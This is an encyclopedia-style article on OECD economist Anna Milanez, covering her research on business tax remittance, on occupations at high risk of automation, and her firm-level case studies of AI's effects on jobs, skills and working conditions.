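# Anna Milanez: her career at the OECD and her research on AI and work

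## Education, posts and the move from tax to work

Anna Milanez is a labour market economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that produces research and policy standards for its mostly rich member countries. She studies how new technology affects jobs. Her best-known project is *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), which presents nearly 100 case studies of AI in manufacturing and finance workplaces in eight countries. The case studies form one of the larger collections of firm-level interviews on AI at work. The OECD also used them in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of its 2023 Employment Outlook, where it cautioned that the evidence covers only those two sectors.

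Milanez works in the OECD's Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs. Her research on AI is part of the AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS) programme, which began in 2020 with funding from Germany's labour ministry. According to the OECD's *2026 International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* (2026), the programme analyses how AI affects the labour market, skills and social policy.

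Her main publications are working papers. The standard notice in her 2019 tax paper with Barbara Bratta attributes the opinions to the authors and states that they should not be reported as the official position of the OECD or its members. It also describes working papers as preliminary results or research in progress. However, government delegates commented on that paper, and the director of the OECD's tax centre authorised its release. The Employment Outlook, by contrast, is a publication of the OECD itself, so its recommendations are not necessarily hers, even where they are based on her interviews.

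### From the tax centre to the Future of Work team

The fullest account of her career is *Anna Milanez*, a 2022 OECD speaker biography. She holds a PhD in economics from Harvard University. Before her labour research, she was at the OECD's Centre for Tax Policy, where she led work on taxing non-standard workers (people who are not full-time, permanent employees) and contributed to work on taxing digitalised firms. By 2022 she was running the AI case studies and had recently finished a project on occupations said to be at risk of automation.

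Her published biographies do not give the subject or year of her thesis, or the date she changed directorates. She probably moved between March 2019, when her second tax study came out, and May 2021, when a presentation placed her in the employment directorate. At a session in 2023, the OECD introduced her as a member of its Future of Work team and the leader of the case studies being discussed. By 2026 the OECD was also crediting her with an employer survey on algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

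That last biography comes from the fifth AI-WIPS conference, held from 30 March to 1 April 2026, and does not link her to a session. The most likely one is the 31 March panel that the organisers announced in the OECD's *Governing algorithmic management tools* (2026), because they built it around the survey she had led. The published programme does not confirm that she was on the panel. She has also been a speaker for the Vienna Chamber of Labour (Arbeiterkammer Wien), which represents employees. Its undated profile, *Anna Milanez*, lists the same post and degree.

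### Owing a tax, sending it and bearing it

In *Legal tax liability, legal remittance responsibility and tax incidence*, Milanez (2017) looked beyond corporate income tax, which tends to be the only tax considered in arguments over whether business pays enough. A firm's legal tax liability is the total of the taxes the law imposes on the firm itself, such as corporate income tax and the employer's share of social security contributions. Its legal remittance responsibility is the total it must collect and send to the state on behalf of others, such as income tax on wages or value-added tax on sales. Economic incidence, a separate concept, is about who ends up poorer because of a tax.

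Suppose a firm hires someone at a gross wage of €3,000 a month (the figures are illustrative). The firm is legally liable for €600 in social contributions on top of the wage. It also withholds €450 of income tax and €300 of employee contributions from the wage, which the worker owes and the firm passes on to the state. The firm therefore sends the state €1,350 a month, less than half of which is its own liability.

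Neither sum shows who bears the cost. If the firm would have paid a gross wage of €3,600 without the employer contribution, the worker bears the entire €600 through lower pay. If it would have paid €3,400, the worker bears €400, and the firm's owners bear the other €200, or its customers do through higher prices.

Milanez calculated the two legal measures for 24 OECD countries, using tax revenue for 2014. She found that, on average, businesses were liable for 33.5% of all tax revenue and remitted another 45.3% for others, so nearly four-fifths of revenue reached governments through businesses. Hodge reproduced her national figures for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, in *Contrary to “Fair Share” Claims, Businesses are Central to Tax Collection Systems*. Businesses' own liabilities ranged from 19.4% of revenue in Portugal to 52.0% in the Czech Republic, and the taxes they remitted for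 others ranged from 24.5% in France to 64.2% in the United States. Together, the two measures come to about 53% of revenue in Switzerland and 95% in the Netherlands.

The averages are unweighted, as York pointed out in *New OECD Study Quantifies Crucial Role of Businesses in the Tax System*, so Luxembourg counts for as much as the United States. York also noted that the American figure for firms' own liabilities is too low, because data on the property taxes they pay were not available.

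Hodge used the results to rebut the charge that corporations do not pay their fair share. They cannot rebut it, because they cover unincorporated businesses as well as corporations and, as Milanez had warned, do not show who bears the burden of the taxes. The largest component of the 33.5% is social security contributions, at 11.9% of total revenue, slightly ahead of taxes on business income at 11.5%. Hodge accepts that economists generally think workers bear the employer's share of those contributions through lower wages, so on Hodge's own account employees bear a good part of what business "pays".

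Milanez reviewed other economists' estimates of who bears the burden of taxes. Most of the empirical work concerned the corporate income tax, and she judged it likely that at least 30% of that tax falls on labour. A tax on profits lowers the return on capital, so firms invest less and their demand for workers falls. York's *New OECD Study Reviews Research on Who Bears the Burden* gave a range of 30% to 70% for the most robust of the reviewed studies. Taxes on wages fall mostly on workers and sales taxes mostly on consumers, with exceptions in both cases.

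The review also covered a study of American diesel taxes, which found that who remits a tax to the government can affect who bears it. Economists had long assumed that it made no difference. When states moved collection further up the supply chain, fewer businesses handled the money and evasion became harder. Evasion had helped sellers undercut one another, so more of the tax then showed up in the price at the pump. Milanez called for more research on this and on the costs that firms incur in collecting taxes for the state.

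### When a contractor is cheaper than an employee

Her second tax study, *Taxation and the future of work* (Milanez and Bratta, 2019), modelled the 2017 tax rules of eight countries to test whether the same work is taxed differently when done by an employee or a self-employed person. *Tax and Changing Labor Markets* (2019), a post on the tax law blog Surly Subgroup, dates the paper to 21 March 2019. A separate *Annex* by Milanez and Bratta sets out the rules country by country.

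Milanez and Bratta's main measure is the payment wedge, the share of a firm's total spending on a worker that goes to the state and to compulsory schemes, such as pension funds and health insurers, rather than to the worker's take-home pay. To isolate the firm's incentive, they started with an unmarried, childless employee on the average wage and calculated what the firm would have to spend for a contractor to take home the same amount.

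The result was starkest in the Netherlands. A Dutch employee on the average gross wage of €50,909 took home €31,821 and cost the firm €64,960, a wedge of 51%. An unincorporated self-employed worker with the same take-home pay cost €40,911, a wedge of 22.3%, which saved the firm about €24,000 a year. A contractor who worked through their own company cost €53,074. Contractors cost less partly because firms did not owe employer's social contributions on them, and Dutch law did not require contractors to make up the difference. Unincorporated workers could also deduct €7,280 from their taxable income, and then a further 14% of what remained.

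The worker had the same incentive. If the firm spent €64,960 in either case, the unincorporated contractor took home €44,434, about €12,600 more than the employee.

Elsewhere the gap was often small, and in Italy it was reversed:

| Country | Wedge for an employee | Wedge for an unincorporated self-employed worker |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 51.0% | 22.3% |
| Argentina | 32.3% | 18.0% (6.4% under a simplified regime) |
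| Australia | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| United Kingdom | 30.9% | 20.4% |
| Hungary | 46.2% | 43.0% (low-skilled sole trader) |
| Sweden | 43.1% | 40.4% |
| United States | 32.7% | 31.8% |
| Italy | 47.7% | 49.7% |

Some of these numbers depend heavily on assumptions. The model assumes that people who own a company take 75% of their income as wages and 25% as profit. British owner-managers usually paid themselves a wage of £8,164 and took the rest as profit, which cut their wedge from 25.4% to 18.8%. On that more realistic assumption, the company owner had the lowest wedge in Britain, rather than the sole trader shown in the table.

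It is harder to judge whether such gaps are unfair, and Milanez and Bratta examined the usual arguments for them. One is that the self-employed take greater risks and deserve lower taxes in return. Milanez and Bratta replied that contractors in a competitive market should charge more for bearing risk, so the state need not compensate them, although workers with little bargaining power may be unable to charge more. Another is that employees have stronger legal rights and should pay for them through higher taxes. But employers, not the treasury, bear the cost of those rights, and wages should already reflect it.

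They gave more weight to differences in benefits. Where employees' contributions buy pensions or unemployment insurance that contractors do not receive, there is a reason to charge employees more. This also qualifies the Dutch example, in which the two workers take home the same pay but the employee is better protected. Part of the €24,000 corresponds to insurance that the contractor does not have, and a prudent contractor would spend some of the take-home pay on private cover.

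The calculations show an incentive but don't measure how many firms or workers acted on it. Milanez and Bratta wrote that the tax system "may be driving increases in self-employment in the Netherlands", but they did not claim that tax was the only or main motive. Firms that use contractors also lose benefits such as closer oversight of the work and the gains from training their own staff. The underlying trend was uncertain too, because surveys of non-standard work use different questions and terms and are hard to compare, according to the Surly Subgroup post.

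The 2019 paper is the visible link between her tax research and her labour research. Its abstract already discusses whether non-standard work offers flexibility or reflects a decline in job quality driven by automation, globalisation and the market power of large employers. Automation and job quality became her main subjects after the move. Her biographies don't explain the move.

### Publications and colleagues

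Milanez wrote her first major study in the new field, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), with Alexandre Georgieff. She published the AI case studies as sole author in 2023. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which she wrote with Lemmens and Ruggiu, reported the employer survey.

| Year | Publication | Co-authors | OECD series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Legal tax liability, legal remittance responsibility and tax incidence* | None | Taxation |
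| 2019 | *Taxation and the future of work*, with a separate annex | Barbara Bratta | Taxation |
| 2021 | *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* | Alexandre Georgieff | Social, Employment and Migration |
| 2023 | *The impact of AI on the workplace* | None | Social, Employment and Migration |
| 2025 | *Algorithmic management in the workplace* | Annikka Lemmens, Carla Ruggiu | Artificial Intelligence |

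Milanez is the sole author of the case studies, but her OECD colleagues Stijn Broecke, Mark Keese, Marguerita Lane and Morgan Williams supervised the project or supplied material for it. Broecke and Lane had earlier commented on her 2019 tax paper, according to its acknowledgements.

Three of the four also wrote the companion to her case studies (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023), which has the same main title and reports OECD surveys of employers and workers. Both groups were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions, but they had concerns, including about job loss. The two papers complement each other, since surveys can measure opinion across many workplaces and interviews can show how a particular job changed. But they are not independent checks, because the same small group of economists worked on both and both cover only manufacturing and finance.

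## Whether jobs at high risk of automation disappeared

During the 2010s, economists published a series of estimates of how many jobs machines could take over. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) compared one set of these estimates with later changes in employment to see whether the occupations that looked most automatable in 2012 had lost jobs by 2019. Most had not, but they had grown much more slowly than other occupations, for reasons that are less clear.

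### How economists estimate automation risk

Automation risk is an estimate of the extent to which machines could do a job's tasks. A job at high risk may still not be automated, because a machine may cost more than the worker or customers may prefer a person.

Frey and Osborne, whose 2013 study started much of the debate, rated whole occupations for risk of automation. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, a 2016 OECD working paper, set out the objection that people with the same job title do different things, and that even a high-risk occupation usually includes many tasks that are hard to automate. Suppose 60 of 100 bookkeepers spend their days recording invoices and the other 40 mostly advise clients. Rating the occupation puts all 100 jobs at high risk, while rating each job by its tasks puts only 60 at high risk. Under the task-based method, 9% of jobs in 21 OECD countries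 were automatable.

Georgieff and Milanez used later task-based estimates, which Nedelkoska and Quintini produced for the OECD in 2018 from a 2012 survey of adults' skills. The less a job depends on skills that are still difficult to automate, the higher its estimated risk. These skills include negotiating complex social relationships and doing physical work in an unstructured environment, according to Hyee's OECD account of the method.

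Nedelkoska and Quintini counted a job as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%. By that standard, 14% of jobs were at high risk on average, and 10% in the United States. Another third faced significant change, according to Broecke. Across countries, the high-risk share ranged from 6.5% of jobs in Norway to 34.6% in the Slovak Republic. Across occupations, it ranged from 1.1% for chief executives and senior officials to 50.1% for food preparation assistants.

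### Growth in every country, but a gap between occupations

Georgieff and Milanez followed 38 occupations in 21 countries, nearly all European, from 2012 to 2019. According to Marrison, who summarised the paper for the US innovation group SSTI, they believed they were the first to test the OECD's task-based ratings against later employment.

Employment grew in all 21 countries. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), a policy brief based on the paper, puts the average increase at 8.4%. Ireland had the largest, at 23.5%, and Finland the smallest, at 3.3%. Employment growth was no weaker in countries with more high-risk jobs in 2012, and Marrison reports that it was faster.

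Recovery from the 2008 financial crisis accounted for part of the general growth in employment, but it does not explain why high-risk countries kept up, because the countries hit hardest by the crisis were not the ones with the highest automation risk. The result also held after adjustments for differences in wealth, taxes, regulation and labour market institutions. One possible reason is that automation lets firms produce more per hour and cut their prices, so customers buy more and firms need more staff, even though each unit takes less labour. Productivity tended to rise faster in the high-risk countries, and countries that added more industrial robots did not have weaker employment growth. With only 21 countries, these patterns are suggestive at best.

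The difference between occupations was much clearer. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the 38 occupations and 18% in the other half. The dividing line is where roughly 18% of an occupation's jobs are at high risk, so the riskier half includes occupations in which most jobs were not at high risk, such as electrical workers and keyboard clerks.

Both growth figures also give each occupation equal weight, however many people work in it. Measured this way, employment grew by an average of 12% across all occupations in the 21 countries, but fell by about 2% in Finland. When every worker counts equally, the averages are 8.4% for the 21 countries together and 3.3% for Finland. The 6% is therefore the growth of a typical high-risk occupation, and the total number of people in high-risk occupations may have grown by more or less.

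### Slower growth and net job destruction

An occupation can grow more slowly than another without losing jobs. Suppose a country has one high-risk and one low-risk occupation, each with 100 jobs in 2012. The table shows two ways total employment could reach 224 by 2019.

| | High-risk occupation | Low-risk occupation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2019, at the growth rates in the study | 106 | 118 | 224 |
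| 2019, with net losses in the high-risk occupation | 94 | 130 | 224 |

Suppose a country has 200 jobs, split equally between an occupation at high risk of automation and one at low risk. If neither occupation shrinks but the low-risk one grows faster, the high-risk occupation's share of jobs can fall from 50% to about 47%. If the high-risk occupation instead loses six jobs and the low-risk one gains more than six, total employment still rises. The country has lost jobs overall only if the total falls below 200. Georgieff and Milanez found no country where employment fell.

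An occupation can grow overall even while many of its workers lose their jobs. The high-risk occupation could have grown from 100 to 106 jobs by losing 20 and creating 26, and the people who lost their jobs may not be the ones who got the new ones. Net growth also doesn't show how many jobs there would have been without automation. If the occupation would otherwise have grown by 18%, automation prevented 12 jobs from being created.

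Employment fell in six of the 38 occupations. The steepest fall, 13.5%, was among "other clerical support workers", a category for office staff not classified elsewhere. Handicraft and printing workers, skilled agricultural workers, metal and machinery workers and sales workers also declined. The sixth occupation is uncertain because the text of the OECD's brief lists skilled forestry, fishery and hunting workers, while its chart shows agricultural labourers among the bottom six instead. The brief describes all the shrinking occupations as high-risk, although its ranking places sales workers slightly below average risk.

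The ratings were also badly wrong for some occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, but their employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except information technology professionals, whose employment grew by 51.3%. Employment also grew faster than average among assemblers, the group with the third-highest risk.

For every 10 percentage points of extra automation risk, the time workers had spent with their current employer, adjusted for age, fell by the equivalent of about a month over the seven years. The effect was stronger for older workers. The fall in tenure suggests that more people were leaving high-risk jobs, although it does not show whether they quit or lost them. Slow hiring alone would tend to raise average tenure, because there would be fewer newcomers.

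### Why low-educated workers kept pace

In 2012, 74% of low-educated workers were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 53% of those with a middle level of education and 13% of the highly educated. Low-educated people's employment rate kept pace with that of the other groups, even though they were the most exposed to slow growth in those occupations.

Georgieff and Milanez explained this mainly by the group's shrinking size. The low-educated share of the working-age population fell by an average of 4 percentage points. If 60 of 100 low-educated people have jobs, and later 54 of 90 do, six fewer people are employed, but the employment rate is still 60%.

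This is only partly reassuring, because the low-educated people who remained in work became more concentrated in risky occupations, and their share in the six riskiest rose by 5.9%. An employment rate also doesn't measure pay, hours, or whether people who lost factory jobs found equally good ones.

### What else could explain the gap

Comparing occupations within the same country rules out explanations that affect all occupations equally. A general economic recovery, for example, could not make clerks fall behind nurses if it lifted all employment equally. But other changes favoured particular occupations. Ageing populations need more health workers, farm employment in rich countries has been falling for generations, and some manufacturing has moved to countries with lower wages. Each of these would widen the gap between occupations at high and low risk of automation even if firms had automated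 nothing.

Education is an even more awkward explanation. Georgieff and Milanez assumed that demand for low-educated workers fell and that supply happened to fall with it, but employers may have filled fewer low-skilled jobs simply because fewer people were available for them. Wages would help to distinguish the two explanations, since pay should rise if workers were scarce and be held down if jobs were.

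The OECD's brief called the risk estimates "good predictors" of employment growth. That is fair for the averages. But Nedelkoska and Quintini based the estimates on 2012 data about jobs and published them in 2018, near the end of the period, so the estimates were not a forecast made in 2012.

Occupational totals also cannot show which employers automated, or whether those same employers cut jobs. They also miss changes in tasks within jobs that survive, which was the most common outcome in the AI case studies Milanez published two years later. Georgieff and Milanez wrote cautiously that "anxiety around a jobless future may be overblown". They recommended retraining, social protection for people between jobs and better preparation of young people for skilled work. They also warned that the pandemic might speed up automation.

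The main limitation of the result today is that its data end three years before ChatGPT. The ratings also treated the work of IT professionals as fairly safe, but software engineering is now among the occupations most exposed to generative AI. A later OECD policy paper, *Using AI in the workplace*, puts about 27% of employment in the occupations at highest risk, using a measure that takes AI into account. The 27% counts everyone in the riskiest occupations, while the earlier 14% counted individual high-risk jobs, so the difference does not mean that the risk has doubled.

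### Cuts, hiring freezes and jobs never created

The OECD returned to the question on 1 December 2026 with *The employment impact of AI*, a brief on its new surveys of employers and workers. The brief found no widespread displacement by AI across 14 countries, but AI appeared to pose a larger risk to early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers. Its summary does not credit Milanez.

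The surveys covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. The OECD's own description of them lists 13 countries rather than 14. These surveys are much broader than the 2022 round, which covered two sectors in seven countries.

The Russian newspaper article *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to dismissals", Kommersant, 2026) gives preliminary figures. Over the previous year, 39% of employers that used AI increased their staff and 11% cut it, while 12% of employers that did not use AI made cuts. Few employers named AI as the main reason for a reduction, and 71% of AI users expected it to have no effect on staff numbers in the coming year.

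Among employers that linked cuts to AI, 38% had frozen hiring, 28% had laid people off, and another 31% had done both. Of these employers, 47% said that early-career staff had suffered more than experienced staff. Because the group is small, this figure is a weak basis for estimating how many young people AI has affected.

Workers were more worried than their employers. About 8% of workers knew of AI-related cuts where they worked, and 16% seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year. This fear was more common among young people and those who had not completed secondary school.

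AI may have had an effect even though the rates of cuts were nearly identical, at 11% and 12%. Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster. An employer that hired five people also counts as growing, even if it would have needed ten without AI. The 2021 study has the same problem, because slower growth could mean jobs that were never created.

A US report from November 2026 examined that possibility. In it, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend implied. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers attributed the shortfall to firms not hiring people, rather than to layoffs. White-collar employment had also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023,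 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers named AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced hiring. AI fits their figures on job advertisements somewhat better than these other explanations do. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But those industries may also have over-hired the most during the pandemic.

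In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They adjusted for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a rise in interest rates, so these would not explain the fall. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour rather than assisting it.

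French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with their own earlier employment paths. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11% further behind their paths than non-adopters had, through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which is hard to reconcile with the OECD's finding that the risk is greater at large employers. The findings may differ partly because the studies measure different things.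 A company with 10,000 staff is more likely than one with 20 to have made at least one AI-related cut, even if it has lost a smaller share of its jobs. The Danish adopters that shrank were too small to affect national employment, and adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the jobs lost in AI-exposed industries.

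## What AI changed in the firms she studied

In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Milanez moved from studying occupational totals to studying individual firms, using interviews with people inside them to learn what had changed after AI arrived. She concluded that firms had reorganised jobs more often than they had eliminated them. That is probably right for the AI of 2021 and 2022 in its first year or so of use. The interviews are weaker evidence of how workers felt about the change and how many people the firms would have hired without AI.

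### Ninety firms and 343 interviews

Research teams in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States recruited 90 firms and wrote 96 case studies, each about one AI system and the workers it affected most. Fifty of the cases were in manufacturing and 38 in finance. The OECD added energy, which had seven cases, and logistics, which had one, because the teams struggled to find enough firms using AI.

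The teams conducted 343 interviews in 2021 and 2022, by video or phone. Of these, 325 were for the case studies, and the other 18 were with union representatives and AI developers about their general views. Interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and were one-to-one, so workers did not have to answer in front of their managers.

The study covers AI in a firm's core business, such as detecting fraud or inspecting parts. It leaves out AI for hiring and personnel management, which can affect every occupation in a firm and so says little about any one of them. Where a firm had several AI systems, the OECD advised the teams to pick the one with the most interesting consequences for workers. As Milanez acknowledged, the study's percentages therefore describe these 96 cases and not firms in general.

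### Why most firms kept the same number of jobs

In 77% of the cases, interviewees reported no change in the number of jobs in the most affected occupation. In about half of these, the firm had wanted better quality or more output rather than lower labour costs. One manufacturer, for example, introduced image recognition to find faults in circuit boards, which workers had previously inspected through microscopes. Workers then corrected faults faster and each produced more boards. The firm chose to increase output rather than make the same number of boards with fewer people.

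In the other half, AI took over part of a job and workers spent more time on the rest. At an Austrian drug manufacturer, a video system began documenting incidents on the production line, which workers had been writing up on paper. The paperwork was such a small part of the job that automating it could not replace anyone. Some interviewees also said their AI was too weak to replace people, especially when it was a chatbot.

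AI often took over workers' tasks, but their jobs could survive. Milanez found slightly more cases in which AI took over a task than cases in which it only helped with one.

| Effect on the task | Example | What workers did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped with it | At a US medical device manufacturer, a magnified video overlay showed whether a wire mesh was in the right position | They still assembled the part, and the share of rejects fell from 50% to 48% |
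| AI took over all of it | At a US risk management firm, software found the relevant 5 to 10 pages in contracts that were often hundreds of pages long | Lawyers assessed the risks, and could cover every contract instead of a sample |
| AI took over the simple cases | At several financial firms, software sorted customers' emails | Clerks sorted only the emails that the software could not, which at one firm meant 80% fewer |

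The same technology can help workers in one firm and replace them in another. A Japanese insurer used software that transcribed customers' calls, searched past cases and suggested answers to its staff. Another firm could use a chatbot to give such answers directly to customers.

A Canadian life insurer introduced a machine-learning model to approve straightforward applications. Its underwriters, who assess applicants' risks, still handled the applications that the model recommended declining or could not process. By one estimate, the model did the work of five full-time underwriters. The insurer cut no jobs, because it had enough complicated applications, such as those from people with several illnesses, to keep the underwriters busy.

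As an illustration, suppose the insurer had 20 underwriters and simple applications took up the time of five of them. Once the model handles those applications, 15 people can do the rest, so all 20 stay busy only if the complicated work grows by a third. Without the model, the insurer would then have needed 25 underwriters. It therefore employs five fewer people than it would have, even though nobody lost a job.

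Milanez's categories do not clearly separate such cases. As an example of AI having no effect on jobs, she quotes a US bank manager who wanted to "maintain headcount and use automation to grow". In her discussion of slower hiring, she quotes a US bank manager, possibly the same one, who wanted to "grow with the same number of people". Interviewees in 20% of all cases said that hiring had slowed or probably would. The 77% is best read as the share of cases without visible cuts, and AI may have slowed hiring in some of them.

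### Where jobs disappeared

In the remaining 23% of cases, about 22 of the 96, the most affected occupation shrank. Half of these firms moved workers to other roles, and the other half waited for people to retire or leave and did not replace them. Milanez reports that the firms did not make these workers redundant. However, a union representative at a Canadian financial company said that automation there sometimes led to redundancies, usually a handful at a time, which could add up.

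At a Canadian manufacturer of car parts, employment fell even as sales grew. Workers used to guide the machines that cut metal moulds, but with the new software they set the parameters and supervise. The owner said the firm had once sold $5 million of products with 75 staff and now sold about $20 million with 50. Sales per worker had therefore risen sixfold, from about $67,000 to $400,000. The job losses came largely through retirements, and the owner attributed them to global price competition and the ageing of skilled tradespeople as well as to AI.

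Analysts at an Austrian bank used to train students to collect figures from companies' financial filings and do basic balance-sheet analysis. Software took over this work, and the entry-level job disappeared. The case looks more important now than it did in 2023 because several later studies have found that AI's effects on employment fall mainly on young people.

The interviews were likely to find only small effects on employment because they covered at most the first year after a system's introduction, when many firms were still keeping staff in case the AI failed. A human resources manager at an Austrian insurer said that the firm kept manual skills "in stock" and would need them less the longer the system ran reliably. Later interviews might have found more job cuts or, as Milanez pointed out, more hiring if higher productivity had let firms lower their prices and attract more customers.

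Firms also suggested which AI systems to discuss. Several research teams warned the OECD that firms might have offered flattering examples, and Milanez conceded that the study's design could do little about this. She replied that she had emphasised themes common to most of the 96 cases, and that the same patterns had appeared in a parallel survey. Emphasising common themes is a weak safeguard, because those themes would be flattering too if most firms offered flattering examples, so the survey is a better check.

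### A less reassuring survey

The companion survey by Lane, Williams and Broecke, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in the same countries as the case studies, except Japan. It took place in January and February 2022, according to Lane's Korean-language summary, *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과*. The survey and case study teams consulted closely when developing their questions so that they could compare the results.

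Much of the survey supports Milanez's findings. Most employers that used AI said it had not changed their staff numbers. About 70% said it had automated tasks, and 50% said it had created new ones. The consulting firm Capgemini's *AI AND WORK* adds that about two-thirds of companies responded to changing skill needs with training, while fewer than one in five used attrition or redundancies.

In the survey, more employers said AI had reduced employment than said it had increased it. In firms that had adopted AI, 20% of finance workers and 15% of manufacturing workers knew someone at their company who had lost a job because of it. Dozens of people may know about a single dismissal, so these figures are not rates of job loss. But they are hard to reconcile with the 96 case studies, which contain almost no redundancies. The most likely explanation is that firms that had dismissed people were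 less willing to take part in the case studies, or chose to discuss a different AI system.

Three in five workers also feared that AI would replace them within ten years, according to The Next Web's *OECD* (2023), a technology news report, and two in five worried about lower wages. Milanez called the survey and interview findings "surprisingly aligned". That is fair for the most common outcome, no change in staff numbers, but much less so for job losses.

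### Skills, pay and older workers

Skill requirements stayed the same in about 60% of cases, rose in 30% and fell in 9%. Where they rose, workers often had to interpret data, check the AI's output or handle more difficult customers. A Japanese bank, for instance, used AI for preliminary mortgage checks, which treated applicants' information as correct. The bank warned staff that relying too heavily on the results could lead them to miss errors and fraud.

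Skill requirements fell mostly in manufacturing. Workers at an Austrian steel manufacturer had needed weeks or months to learn to straighten rods for oil drilling, but with AI controlling the machine, they could learn the job in less than a day. Existing workers' pay did not change, but new recruits earned less. The owner of a Canadian firm that cuts glass tiles said that "the skill is built into the machine, not into the person", which made it easier to find staff. Several union representatives worried that employers would use such machines to replace retiring skilled workers with cheaper, less skilled ones.

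Wages stayed the same in 84% of cases and rose in 15%. The increases were mostly in Austria, where collective agreements cover about 95% of workers. At one insurer there, AI handled simple enquiries and left staff with harder ones, and their collective agreement entitled them to higher pay for more demanding work. The cases are few, but they suggest that harder work leads to higher pay mainly where workers have the bargaining power to insist on it.

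Interviewees often said that older workers found it harder to adapt, particularly in manufacturing. But these accounts came from managers, developers and younger colleagues, and no older worker described being sceptical of AI or unwilling to use it. Milanez cautioned that managers and developers might be projecting their own biases. The steel manufacturer never tested how well its long-serving workers would adapt. It kept them away from the new machines to avoid conflict and recruited younger people to run them. About 80% of the workers from the old machine moved to other departments, and the rest retired.

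Low-skilled workers also faced particular difficulty. Some firms thought the gap between their workers' skills and the new requirements was too large and preferred to hire new people. But simpler machines opened some jobs to people with little experience or limited English.

### Less tedium, more pressure

Milanez thought better job quality might be AI's "strongest endorsement" from a worker's point of view. At a British flood-risk company, staff no longer had to search maps for small errors and had more time for research and planning. At a Canadian manufacturer, cutting machines used to throw hot steel chips across the shop floor, and workers built plywood partitions to protect one another. Once software guided the cutting, the firm could enclose the machines, and injuries fell.

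Firms often used the time AI saved to demand more work. At a Canadian insurer, sales agents had been checking customers' accounts at random for problems. A model that predicted which customers were likely to complain halved their workload, and they could finally meet their daily call targets. The insurer then gave them more calls. A worker at a British financial firm found the workload more manageable but also described "a stark increase in work intensity".

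Even dull tasks can be useful as breaks. When software took over the paperwork at a German sheet-metal manufacturer, workers lost the break it had given them from lifting and sorting heavy parts. For this reason, a developer at a Canadian manufacturer left about 10% of the easy work to people.

Some AI systems also collected data on the people using them. A British financial company's chatbot system recorded how long customer service staff spent on calls, how many chats they had open and which files they used. Their union representative said this increased stress, partly because the company could use the data in performance reviews, bonus decisions and disciplinary proceedings.

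The choice of interviewees matters most for these findings. Managers, human resources staff and people in charge of introducing AI gave 60% of the interviews, while workers and their representatives gave only 26%. Firms often ignored requests to speak to workers or replied that doing so would add nothing. The Irish team interviewed two workers and the Canadian team four. To compensate, the OECD encouraged the teams to interview national union officials. Milanez considered 26% a good representation overall.

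She also noted that developers and project leaders were far more positive than workers. At one insurer, software settled simple health insurance claims, and the project leader said that it took work away from teams. A claims handler there had noticed no real difference. The queue had shrunk from 50,000 documents to 20,000, still far more than anyone could clear in a day. Reports of better job quality are therefore probably overstated. Reports of more intense work are harder to dismiss, because they came up in most of the cases even though the researchers spoke to so few workers.

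### What works councils could change

Nearly all the Austrian and German firms consulted their works councils. Employees elect these councils, which have legal rights to information and, on some matters, to a say in decisions. Some councils changed the technology. An Austrian bank could have let staff ask its internal chatbot about their own records, such as their salaries. The works council approved only a version that answered general questions, because personal questions could reveal private matters such as a pregnancy.

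A German energy company needed its works council's approval for software that predicted which customers would cancel their contracts. The council agreed after receiving assurances that managers could not use the software to monitor individual workers. It also required the company to report back if the software later led to job cuts.

At an Austrian car manufacturer, the council influenced what happened to workers whose jobs were shrinking. Inspectors used to measure a random sample of car bodies by hand. With a new camera system, they measured only the bodies it flagged, so the firm needed fewer inspectors. The council and the firm encouraged them to retrain, with educational leave or scholarships. Those who gained technical skills earned more, while those who declined training moved to less skilled work.

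The works councils had less influence when firms bought finished products. The Austrian steel manufacturer told its council about the new machine, but neither the council nor the workers could change the design. One German council member complained that firms informed councils once, at the start of a project, and made important decisions later. Many members also lacked the technical knowledge to question what their firms' experts told them. A consultant to Austrian works councils proposed an outside body to test algorithms before firms could use them.

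Formal rights did not guarantee consultation elsewhere either. A British manufacturer had a 1984 agreement that required it to involve the union when new technology might change tasks or reduce jobs. Managers said they had done this, but the two union officials the researchers interviewed knew of no such discussions about the AI systems.

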